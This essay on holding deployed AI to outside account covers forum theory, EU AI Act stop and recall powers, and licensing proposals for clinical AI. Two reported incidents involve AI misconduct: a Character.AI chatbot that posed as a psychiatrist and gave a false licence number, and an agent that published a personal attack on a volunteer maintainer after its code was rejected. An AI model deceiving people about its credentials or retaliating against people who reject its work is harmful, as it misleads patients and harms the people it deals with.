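# External accountability for deployed AI: professional bodies, power to halt, legal records and community review

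## What it means for a deployed AI system to answer to outsiders

External accountability means that a body outside an organisation can examine how the organisation's AI system behaves, demand reasons and impose consequences. Who that body should be becomes a question once the system is in use, such as when a hospital sorts patients with it, a welfare office checks claims with it, or it drives a car through traffic. Its mistakes then affect people who mostly had no part in choosing it. Someone it has already harmed may want an explanation or compensation, while people it could harm next have more need of somebody who can switch it off.

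The people and organisations behind an AI system have to answer for it, because software does not pay fines or feel disgrace. Saying that the system itself "answers" to anyone is shorthand for this.

### An actor and a forum

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a definition that Mark Bovens developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is the body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a regulator, a licensing board (the legal body that decides who may practise a profession) or a community panel.

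The definition is narrow on purpose. In political talk "accountable" often means little more than decent and responsive, and Bovens complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". A later paper by Bovens separates this broad sense from the narrow one, which concerns how the arrangement works, regardless of how the people inside it behave. A clinic with excellent doctors can therefore still lack accountability in the narrow sense.

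An invented case makes the parts easier to see. A clinic uses an AI system to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. One patient takes spironolactone, a heart drug that can push potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. In March an outside laboratory finds her potassium too high. The result reaches her file as a scanned page, but the software reads only the fields where the clinic's own laboratory enters its numbers. In April she asks for a renewal and ticks the box for "no changes". The system approves ninety more days, no doctor looks at the request, and a week later she is in hospital with a disturbed heart rhythm. (Utah has a real pilot of AI prescription renewal, which the state's AI office was pursuing in July 2026 although the medical licensing board wanted it suspended, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026).)

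Removing any one part of the definition leaves something short of accountability. If the clinic publishes its yearly error figures on its website, that is transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability because no particular forum has to read the figures. If the clinic writes to the patient out of goodwill rather than obligation, it can leave out whatever embarrasses it. If a regulator receives a full report but cannot ask about it, the communication goes only one way. A regulator that can ask questions but never reaches a judgement leaves open whether ninety days without a potassium check was acceptable. And if the regulator's conclusions can have no consequences for the clinic, the exchange does not commit anyone to anything.

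Consequences also fail without the earlier steps. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies relevant to accountability in language-model applications, calls liability on its own "punishment without proof". Paying the patient without an inquiry would leave the software still unable to read scanned pages.

Scholars disagree about how severe the consequences must be. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, and uses Magna Carta as an example. In 1215 the English barons could elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the barons' armed force. Bovens also requires that sanctions be possible, but the forum need not use them, and they can include bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself, either. Many ombudsmen cannot punish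 anyone but often secure redress, and an audit office can leave enforcement to a parliament. This looser reading is important for patients' panels, which would rarely qualify under Kun's wording.

Accountability in Bovens's sense also covers only past conduct. Consulting patients before the clinic buys the software is participation, and giving the clinic orders in advance is control. Either may prevent more harm than an inquiry would, but neither requires the clinic to justify what it did.

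### Inside and outside, provider and deployer

The clinic probably has a safety committee. The committee can read every file, call in the staff and switch off the renewal system within hours, which is more than most outside bodies could do. It also counts as a forum, since Bovens allows a superior to be one, and Kun likewise includes a manager who reviews the work of AI developers. But the clinic appoints the committee and pays its members, and the committee can keep its findings inside the clinic. The patient has no right to appear before it. If the fault lies in the purchase of the software, the committee must report this to the people who approved the purchase.

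An outside body has to work out whom to contact about an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the usual terms, which come from the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in 2024. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a private, non-professional activity. So the company that sells the renewal software is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. The receptionist who uses the software is an individual user, and the clinic, as the employer, answers as deployer. The patient is an affected person, and she may never learn that software handled her request.

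The provider and the deployer know different things. The provider knows what it tested, while the clinic knows, or ought to know, that one of its laboratories sends scans. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that many systems run on a general-purpose model from another company, which usually has the most technical expertise but knows the least about where the system ends up. AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, also use outside tools, whose makers may fall into none of the Act's main categories.

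Under an amendment that the EU adopted in June 2026, a firm becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", the Act's label for uses with the heaviest duties. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such an adaptation. For example, a clinic that bought a general office assistant and set it to renewing prescriptions could become a provider if the law classed the new use as high-risk. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

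### The problem of many hands

Several people, including the patient herself, contributed to her being hospitalized, and most of them could defend what they did. The provider's engineers decided which fields the software would read. Somebody at the clinic connected the outside laboratory and let its results arrive as scans. A manager decided that doctors would see only the requests that the software flagged. A doctor who has since left signed the renewal protocol two years ago. The pharmacist filled what looked like a valid prescription, and the patient ticked a box.

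This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that no single person seems responsible for it. Bovens takes the phrase from a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on public officials, and describes the conduct of organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the problem as one of four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, set out in 1996. The other three would also appear at the clinic: the provider would call the unread scan a bug and treat bugs as unavoidable, the receptionist would blame the computer, and the terms of sale would let the provider own the software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

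Bovens lists four ways a forum can still assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation, such as a clinic, as a single actor, so it does not need to find the individual at fault. It can make the person at the top answer for everyone below. It can hold any member responsible for the whole organisation, though Bovens thinks this fits poorly with modern law and morals except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. Bovens considers this last approach the fairest, but it also needs the most evidence. With AI, it requires traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records which system, version, input and person produced a decision.

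All four approaches assume that the forum has found the right organisation. Deployed AI usually involves several, and a judgement against the clinic does not hold the provider to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals and found about as many coded passages describing responsibility lost between organisations (24) as within them (23). One engineer, thinking of Boeing blaming a supplier, imagined an AI developer making the same excuse: "I am just using someone else's component."

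The same study describes "nominal responsibility", where a person is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene in it. The clinic's doctors would be in that position if their names were on the protocol but only the provider could change the software. The evidence consists of only three passages from the interviews and three from the literature, so it shows that the pattern exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

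Blaming the AI system itself achieves nothing. One interviewee compared it to a dog bite, after which the victim sues the owner. That requires finding the owner, which can be difficult. Nguyen and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of a programming library after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The agent had a human-seeming identity online, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. They take the case as a sign that some arrangements of people and systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort" for as long as the arrangement lasts. Changing the arrangement could therefore make accountability possible. In this case, there was no link from the agent to its operator, and a rule requiring operators to register their agents might supply one.

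### Four powers

Four powers determine what a forum can do about a system in use. The power to see gives it access to logs, files, test results and premises. The power to question lets it require people to explain what it has seen. The power to stop, or stop authority, is the legal power to order someone to suspend, restrict or withdraw the system. The power to sanction lets it impose fines, discipline people or award damages.

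Bovens would group stopping with sanctioning, since a forum's veto is one of the consequences an actor may face. For software, it is more useful to separate them. The renewal system keeps handling requests after the patient is admitted to hospital, and a fine two years later does not protect anyone who uses it in the meantime. An order to stop the system would protect those people but would not cover the patient's hospital bills.

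In the European Commission's text, stopping a system can mean withdrawal or recall. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, whereas a recall takes back or disables copies that deployers already have, so withdrawal alone would leave the clinic's copy running.

| Forum | See | Question | Stop | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical board | Yes, in investigating a doctor | Yes, at hearings | The doctor's practice; usually not the software | Yes, against the doctor |
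| Regulator | Yes, including inspections | Yes | Yes, within its legal remit | Yes, mainly fines |
| Court | Yes, once a case is under way | Yes, under oath | Sometimes, by an order against a party | Yes, damages or penalties |
| Patients' panel | What the clinic chooses to share | Yes, but often with no duty to reply | No | Publicity at most |

A medical board has strong powers over physicians, but they usually don't extend to software. According to FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, a page from the federation of the US state medical boards, a board can investigate, hold hearings, issue fines and reprimands, and suspend or revoke a physician's licence. Idaho's statute, in the text on FindLaw, lets the board compel witnesses and records when it finds good cause. Rhode Island's, also on FindLaw, follows the usual pattern of directing discipline at people who hold a licence or registration.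 Because the software has no licence, the board could revoke a doctor's licence and leave the renewal system running, which is one reason some people want to license AI systems too. FSMB (2026) has a workgroup looking at AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no supervision by a physician.

Under EU law, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, national authorities can inspect without notice, enter business premises and take samples of a product to reverse-engineer. They can also fine a provider and require it to withdraw or recall a system. A patient cannot trigger any of this by suing under the AI Act, because the Act gives individuals no right of action. She would have to sue under another law, and courts generally don't act until someone sues.

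Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action deserve a place in the accountability forum, either themselves or through representatives. Yet the community review panel, the forum closest to them, has the fewest powers. Bovens leaves open how far such panels count as accountability mechanisms, since many can neither judge nor sanction. A panel might gain power if a regulator had to act on its findings, much as audit offices draw power from parliaments.

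### Who should hold the powers

There are five competing views on where these powers should lie. Under the professional model, a licensing board would set an AI system's scope of practice (the list of tasks its licence allows) and discipline whoever answers for the system. A second camp would give a public authority the power to halt a running system. Others would rely on courts and affected people, and want records good enough for both to use. Advocates of community review want the people a system affects, or their representatives, to examine it before or during use. Supporters of the regulatory sandbox would let a system operate for a limited time under relaxed rules while a public office collects data. Permanent rules would be written afterwards.

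A country could adopt several of these at once, and the disagreement is largely about which of them would work. It turns on four questions:

- Can outsiders find out what a system did, when the provider and the deployer hold most of the records?
- Can anyone stop a system in time, and what does stopping it cost the people who rely on it?
- Do qualified human reviewers catch the errors, or does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, turn their approval into a formality?
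- Do organisations carry out the duties that the law places on them?

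## The case for professional bodies that license and discipline

Medicine and law already have outside bodies that decide who may do the work and remove people who do it badly. Supporters of the professional model want those bodies, or new ones like them, to oversee AI systems that diagnose patients, prescribe drugs or give legal advice. They disagree about whether to license the AI system itself, as some health-policy researchers propose, or only people, as the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, prefers. Pennsylvania's medical board has gone to court over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, using an ordinary law against unlicensed practice.

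### How a profession holds its members to account

A would-be doctor in the United States must earn an accredited degree, pass national examinations and spend years working under supervision before practising alone. The licence comes with a scope of practice. A physician's is broad, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants have narrower ones and often need an agreement with a supervising or collaborating physician. Through credentialing, a hospital also decides which procedures a doctor may perform on its premises, reviews the results, and can suspend those privileges without waiting for the state board.

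Once a doctor is in practice, the board depends heavily on complaints. When a patient, colleague or hospital reports a problem, the board investigates, and if it finds fault it can fine the doctor, suspend them or order retraining. It reports the outcome to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals must consult before they give a doctor privileges. The board also keeps a public register where patients can look a doctor up. These records make it hard for someone who has lost a licence in one state to start afresh in another.

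This arrangement is attractive for AI partly because a board does not need a written rule for every situation. It asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the invented clinic, software renewed spironolactone for a patient with dangerously high potassium. A legislature would probably never write a rule about laboratory results that arrive as scanned pages, but a doctor on a board would see at once that ninety more days of the drug without a potassium check was poor care.

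Discipline also threatens a person's livelihood, which most people take more seriously than a fine on their employer. Software has no livelihood to lose, so a licence for software has to put pressure on somebody else.

### Licensing the system

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) starts from a mismatch between current AI and current regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats clinical software as a medical device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools on that basis, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. But a generative model can work across many tasks, and different companies may have built the underlying model, tuned it for medicine and added plug-ins. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, notes in its account of the proposal that this leaves nobody clearly accountable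 to the regulator.

The paper also responds to a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe without human approval. Bressman and co-authors think independent practice "may still be a stretch". They do, though, see a precedent in the late nineteenth century, when quack remedies and uneven training led to the licensing of doctors.

Their plan follows the stages of a doctor's career. A developer would first put its model through "AI national board examinations", technical tests of predefined competencies. A model that passed would go on to a "residency", a supervised pilot at accredited health systems with experience of AI. The licence would then specify what the model may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and how a clinician should supervise each function.

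Each hospital's AI committee would still choose which of the licensed functions to allow on site, monitor local quality figures and deactivate the model if those figures fell below a threshold. Every year the developer would run an updated set of tests and report clinical results to the licensing board.

A "digital board" would take complaints about the system, much as a medical board takes complaints about a doctor. It could put the system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. The board could therefore halt the use of software, which medical boards usually cannot do now.

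The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable where the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk. As the system gained autonomy, liability would shift to the developer, which would give developers a reason to be careful about how much autonomy they request.

However, the plan expects autonomy to come first in lower-risk work, so developers would be liable mainly where harm is least likely. Clinicians would remain liable for the dangerous functions, including for harm caused by faults in software they cannot change. Nguyen and colleagues' "nominal responsibility" would therefore persist in those functions.

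Under the proposal, a new federal board would ideally run all this. As a fallback, the FDA could keep assessing products before they reach the market, so developers would not have to apply to fifty states. State medical boards could then handle oversight and discipline, with a federal body coordinating them.

"A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI", by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, published in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026, takes up the idea. It focuses on systems that set their own goals, make plans and carry out tasks without human supervision. The three want such systems because there is a shortage of doctors. Bergman argued in an interview with Penn LDI that AI which helps existing clinicians work faster can only stretch the workforce so far, and may burn it out. In his view, the only way to add real capacity is to let software handle a defined part of care by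 itself.

Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. Human clinicians would then supervise its work in the clinic and review its cases until it had performed adequately on a set volume of patients.

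The system would get a licence only after this, and only for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might cover taking a patient's history and suggesting next steps, while prescriptions would still need a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. The system would pass anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

A clinic that has lost its doctors, as in the example, has nobody on site to review the cases. Remote reviewers could do it, but they would be drawn from the same short supply of doctors, at least for the length of the trial. If the system must hand over every serious case, someone also has to be available to take those cases.

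Bressman and colleagues are flexible about the institution, but Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. States would not judge clinical competence themselves, but they would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

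Bergman also doubts that federal review of powerful models before release, which the White House set out in a 2026 executive order, would serve this purpose. A review of the model comes too early, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". For example, no test of the model alone would have found the unread scans at the invented clinic.

### Licensing only people

The AMA rejects the idea of a licence for software. Its article on a new policy in November 2026 is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, and in the accompanying press release it distinguishes AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine.

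This followed months of similar positions. In June the association's delegates adopted policies that AI should assist people and never make decisions autonomously, according to the AMA's announcement. They applied this to insurers' coverage decisions as well as clinical work. Pierce (2026) reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the delegates also wanted tools to be explainable and to show the evidence behind their output. An August framework, which Owens (2026) describes in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, called for doctors to remain central to care.

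The AMA's October framework for AI agents sounds more open. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) summarizes it as requiring AI to provide evidence before it gains clinical authority. The licensing proposals use similar language and also require a system to prove itself before it is given more to do. The October and November positions are compatible if the authority an AI system earns is always delegated by a doctor or hospital that stays answerable for it, but less so if an agent's record one day justifies letting it work with no doctor involved.

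The AMA is a membership association and cannot discipline anyone. State medical boards can, and their federation, the FSMB, took a similar position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The federation tells its members that boards regulate physicians, not tools. It says that the physician who uses AI is "ultimately responsible" and should answer for any harm, and that physicians should expect more scrutiny as the tools they use come closer to practising medicine.

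Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation must be able to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why. Doctors should get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in that patient's care, and they must check the notes that AI writes for them. Boards do discipline doctors for poor record-keeping, which was the basis for 6 per cent of their disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

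The main advantage of this approach is that it works under existing law. A patient knows whom to complain about, the board has jurisdiction, and a doctor cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. It also gives doctors a reason to refuse bad software, which may indirectly discipline providers.

The FSMB's demands can be hard to meet, though. It accepts that some useful algorithms are too complex for humans to understand, but still expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and to explain why acting on it met the standard of care. Asking for the explanation is fair, because it concerns medicine. But a doctor can do little more than make an educated guess about how an opaque model reached its output. And a doctor who signs off hundreds of outputs a day might not catch a wrong one, even when the rules make clear who is responsible.

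The bigger gap appears when no doctor reviews the case. The 2024 policy assumes that a physician chooses to use a tool on a patient and then judges the result. At the hypothetical clinic, no doctor looked at the renewal request, so a board would have no clinical judgement about that patient to assess.

When the FSMB announced its new workgroup, it asked the group to examine services that companies sell directly to patients, sandbox schemes, and the standards of care that should apply to AI tools. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the federation called in December 2026 for physician-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription.

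That is a clear move away from treating all AI as a doctor's instrument. It could greatly affect companies that build such systems, but only if state boards adopt it. Where a state's law directs discipline at licence-holders, as Rhode Island's does, the board would probably need the legislature's help to apply those standards to a software company. The present position is awkward. In Utah, for example, the medical board could call for the suspension of the state's prescribing pilot, but another office ran it.

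### Treating AI as an unlicensed practitioner

A board can also enforce the rule against practising without a licence, without deciding whether AI systems should be licensed. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine did this on 1 May 2026, when it asked a state court to act against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The service lets people build and talk to chatbot characters. It has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters.

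The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a state investigator's conversation with a chatbot. He searched the service for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It brought up depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

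The character then claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with the General Medical Council in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, claim to practise it, or use a title such as "physician" to suggest that they are authorised to. The board does not have to show that anyone was harmed. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must forbid the conduct until the offender has a licence. The board asked for a cease-and-desist order but not for damages, although the Act allows other civil or criminal penalties.

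This is faster and cheaper than building a national licensing office. It also addresses the problem of many hands. Character.AI's users create the characters, but the board named the company that runs the service. An order against Emilie alone would have achieved little, because the investigator's search found many other characters.

The weakness of the case is that it rests mostly on what the chatbot claimed to be. If the company stopped its characters from claiming medical titles and licences, a user might have much the same conversation about depression with a character that called itself a good listener. The board could then argue that the conversation amounts to practising medicine, but that might also cover the general-purpose assistants that people ask about their symptoms every day. A court that accepted this argument would give medical boards power over a large part of the AI industry,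 while rejecting it would limit them to policing claims to medical titles and licences.

Some states have passed laws specifically for mental health. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a comparable law that year, with penalties of up to $15,000.

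These laws go further than a rule about titles because they cover what the software does. But the Illinois act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a product's label still matters a good deal.

American lawyers have already had this argument about software. Every state restricts the practice of law to lawyers, and in 1999 a federal court in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in wills and other legal forms, broke the state's rule, and banned it. Within months the legislature exempted software that clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. A disclaimer seems a much weaker safeguard for a chatbot than for a program that fills in forms, because the chatbot can give a false licence number a few lines after the disclaimer.

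In England, by contrast, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small-claims courts. The regulator could do this without deciding whether software can be a lawyer, because it authorises firms as well as individual solicitors. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other. The system takes no step without the client's approval and may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent.

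Garfield.Law is one firm doing a narrow kind of work, so its authorisation is weak evidence of how the approach would fare in medicine. Still, licensing the organisation avoids several of the problems with the American proposals. The firm both builds the system and uses it on clients, so the provider and deployer are the same. It remains the same licence-holder when it changes its software, and it has money and a reputation to lose. This arrangement would be harder to apply to a hospital that buys a system from one company, which rents a model from another.

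### How well the analogy holds

Licensing relies on professionals staying much the same after they pass the exam. Doctors usually change slowly, but a provider can replace an AI model overnight. Even if the model stays the same, new instructions, a new data source or a new plug-in can change how the system behaves. Annual retesting, as Bressman and colleagues propose, would miss whatever happened between tests.

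Retesting after every change would solve that problem but delay urgent repairs. As a compromise, the FDA lets medical device manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application. A licensing board could do the same, but it would have to define which changes count as minor, and small changes to language models sometimes have surprising effects.

Copying a model matters as much as updating it. A doctor with a blind spot about potassium endangers only that doctor's patients, but a model with the same blind spot endangers patients at every clinic that uses it. A correction also reaches every copy, and thousands of clinics using one model could produce enough data to reveal a rare error that no single doctor's record would show. But revoking the model's licence could take the service away from all those clinics on the same day, so a board that would readily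 suspend one bad doctor might hesitate to revoke it.

The exam is probably the weakest part of the analogy. Medical exams test a sample of candidates' knowledge, and examiners can expect those candidates to have many untested abilities, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or has misunderstood the question. That expectation is much less safe for software. Leading models would also easily meet the proposed threshold. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, now several generations old, beat the pass mark on licensing-exam questions by more than 20 points.

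Results with actual people can be very different. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and let some of them consult a language model. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may communicate better, but a written exam could not have revealed this gap.

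The supervised period is far more promising if it takes place where the system will be used. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

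A licence tied to one version at one site would guard against that kind of failure. But a system used at 500 clinics and significantly updated four times a year would need 2,000 licences a year, each with its own check. Bressman and colleagues leave the local checks to hospital committees, which keeps the board's workload manageable but returns much of the checking to insiders.

Finally, a revoked licence may not have the lasting effect on a developer that it has on a doctor, because a company whose model lost its licence could submit a successor under a new name. The public database would help only if it listed companies as well as models, and if the board could consider a company's record when it next applied.

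### Whose interests a licence protects

Economists have long suspected that professions use licensing to keep competitors out. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that the American Medical Association had kept doctors' incomes high by limiting their number. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that licensing was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages. Some of that difference may reflect skill that the survey did not measure.

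A dispute about teeth whitening is uncomfortably similar to the AI case. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop offering the service. Most of the complaints that led to the letters were about the newcomers' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

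A medical board that sent an AI company a letter ordering it out of the market could run into the same trouble. The Pennsylvania board took its complaint to a judge, which is slower but leaves the decision to someone who does not compete with the chatbot.

Doctors have something to lose from AI that works without them, so their claim that only humans should practise deserves some suspicion. Rules that are too strict also harm patients. In Bergman's rural example, patients without the AI system would have to wait weeks or drive for hours.

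Doctors' arguments for licensing can still be right even if doctors stand to gain from it. A false licence number deceives patients, and sepsis cases were missed at Michigan, regardless of who benefits from pointing this out. Doctors also know things about care that few outsiders know. GMJ News's *AI in Medicine Needs Physician-Led Licensure, Not Just Technology Standards* (2026) argues on that ground that they should be in charge of licensing decisions, so that tools are clinically appropriate before they reach patients. Developers have at least as much money at stake as doctors do, and Bressman warns states against letting developers set the terms of their own licences.

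This is a good argument for having doctors on the board, but a weaker one for letting them control it. Bergman's federal office would avoid control by a single profession, but patients do not feature much in its design. Developers' fees would fund it, and Bergman names the medical specialty boards and the bodies that accredit doctors' training and hospitals as sources for its competency standards. A licensing body could reduce the suspicion by comparing each AI system with the care its users would otherwise get, which in some places is none, and by giving patients seats.

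## The case for a public authority that can stop a running system

A licensing board has power only over people and systems that need a licence, and most AI systems now in use need none. Supporters of stop authority want a public body that can order a dangerous system halted, whoever built it. They argue mainly that a halt order can protect people whom a fine or court judgement would come too late to help.

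The usual defence of fines and lawsuits is that a company that expects to pay for harm will take care to avoid it. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard work in the economics of law, explains when this fails. The company may not have enough money to pay for all the harm, or it may expect to escape a lawsuit because its victims are scattered or cannot prove what hurt them. Both could apply at the invented clinic, where a small provider might owe more than it owns and the patient might not know that software was involved.

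Deterrence also depends on what the company believes. A provider that thinks its software is sound has no reason to switch it off, however large the eventual fine. An authority that has received similar complaints from forty clinics might know that the software is faulty.

### Three powers to stop

The staff who oversee a system, the organisation that uses it and a regulator may each be able to stop it. The EU's AI Act provides for all three.

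The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the staff overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. A driverless car that brakes to a stop in the middle of a tunnel leaves its passengers unsafe. To stop safely, the renewal software would have to pass its waiting requests to a doctor, because a patient whose request goes unanswered may run out of her heart drug.

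A stop button does not oblige anyone to press it, so the Act relies on the deployer, whose duties are set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the clinic has reason to think the software may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority "without undue delay". The clinic can act sooner than a regulator because it sees the patient's file first. But the clinic itself decides whether it has such a reason, and it can suspend only its own copy of the software.

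A regulator can act against every copy of an AI system in its country. Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority (a body that polices the safety of products on sale) must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority sets, which cannot exceed 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority must itself restrict or ban the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.

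The European Commission's *Article 82* requires authorities to demand measures against a high-risk system that endangers people, even if it complies with the Act. This could matter for the invented clinic, where the software may have passed every test its provider was supposed to run.

This procedure can take five weeks, not counting the evaluation. A separate EU regulation on market surveillance normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order, and the company then has the 15 working days for compliance. In an urgent case, the authority can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards, and it can set a much shorter deadline.

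### What applies in the EU now

Only the regulator's power is in force so far. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend are among the postponed rules, so neither will apply before December 2027.

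The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the authorities' powers kept their original date and have applied since August 2026. The authorities therefore have a strong remedy but few breaches to use it on. They can act against practices that the Act bans outright and against missing transparency notices, but a renewal system without a stop control does not yet breach the Act. Article 82 probably does not help either, because the EU also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

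The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider that sold its renewal software to private clinics in early 2027 and never redesigned it might stay outside the rules indefinitely.

The amendments also changed who can give the order. The European Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

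If a company ignores an order to correct, withdraw or recall a system, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. This gives the company a continuing reason to act quickly, which a single fine would not do once paid. The Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which could affect thousands of systems that other companies have built on it.

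### Powers over data, products and trading

Data-protection law covers part of the gap that the postponement left. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority warn an organisation, order it to change how it handles personal data, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Software that renews prescriptions cannot run without patients' data, so a ban on processing would stop it. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. However, the authority has to find a breach of data-protection law, and a dangerous medical decision may not be one.

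The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but regulators can order recalls of particular products. The FDA can order one when it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and the FDA can then cancel the order or extend it to a recall. The FDA cannot recall a device from hospitals if it decides that removing the device would put patients at greater risk than leaving it there.

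The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a vehicle recall after investigating a safety defect and giving the manufacturer a chance to respond. The manufacturer must then notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge, but owners may keep driving in the meantime. This works well for a defect that a software update can fix, but much less well when engineers have not yet found the cause.

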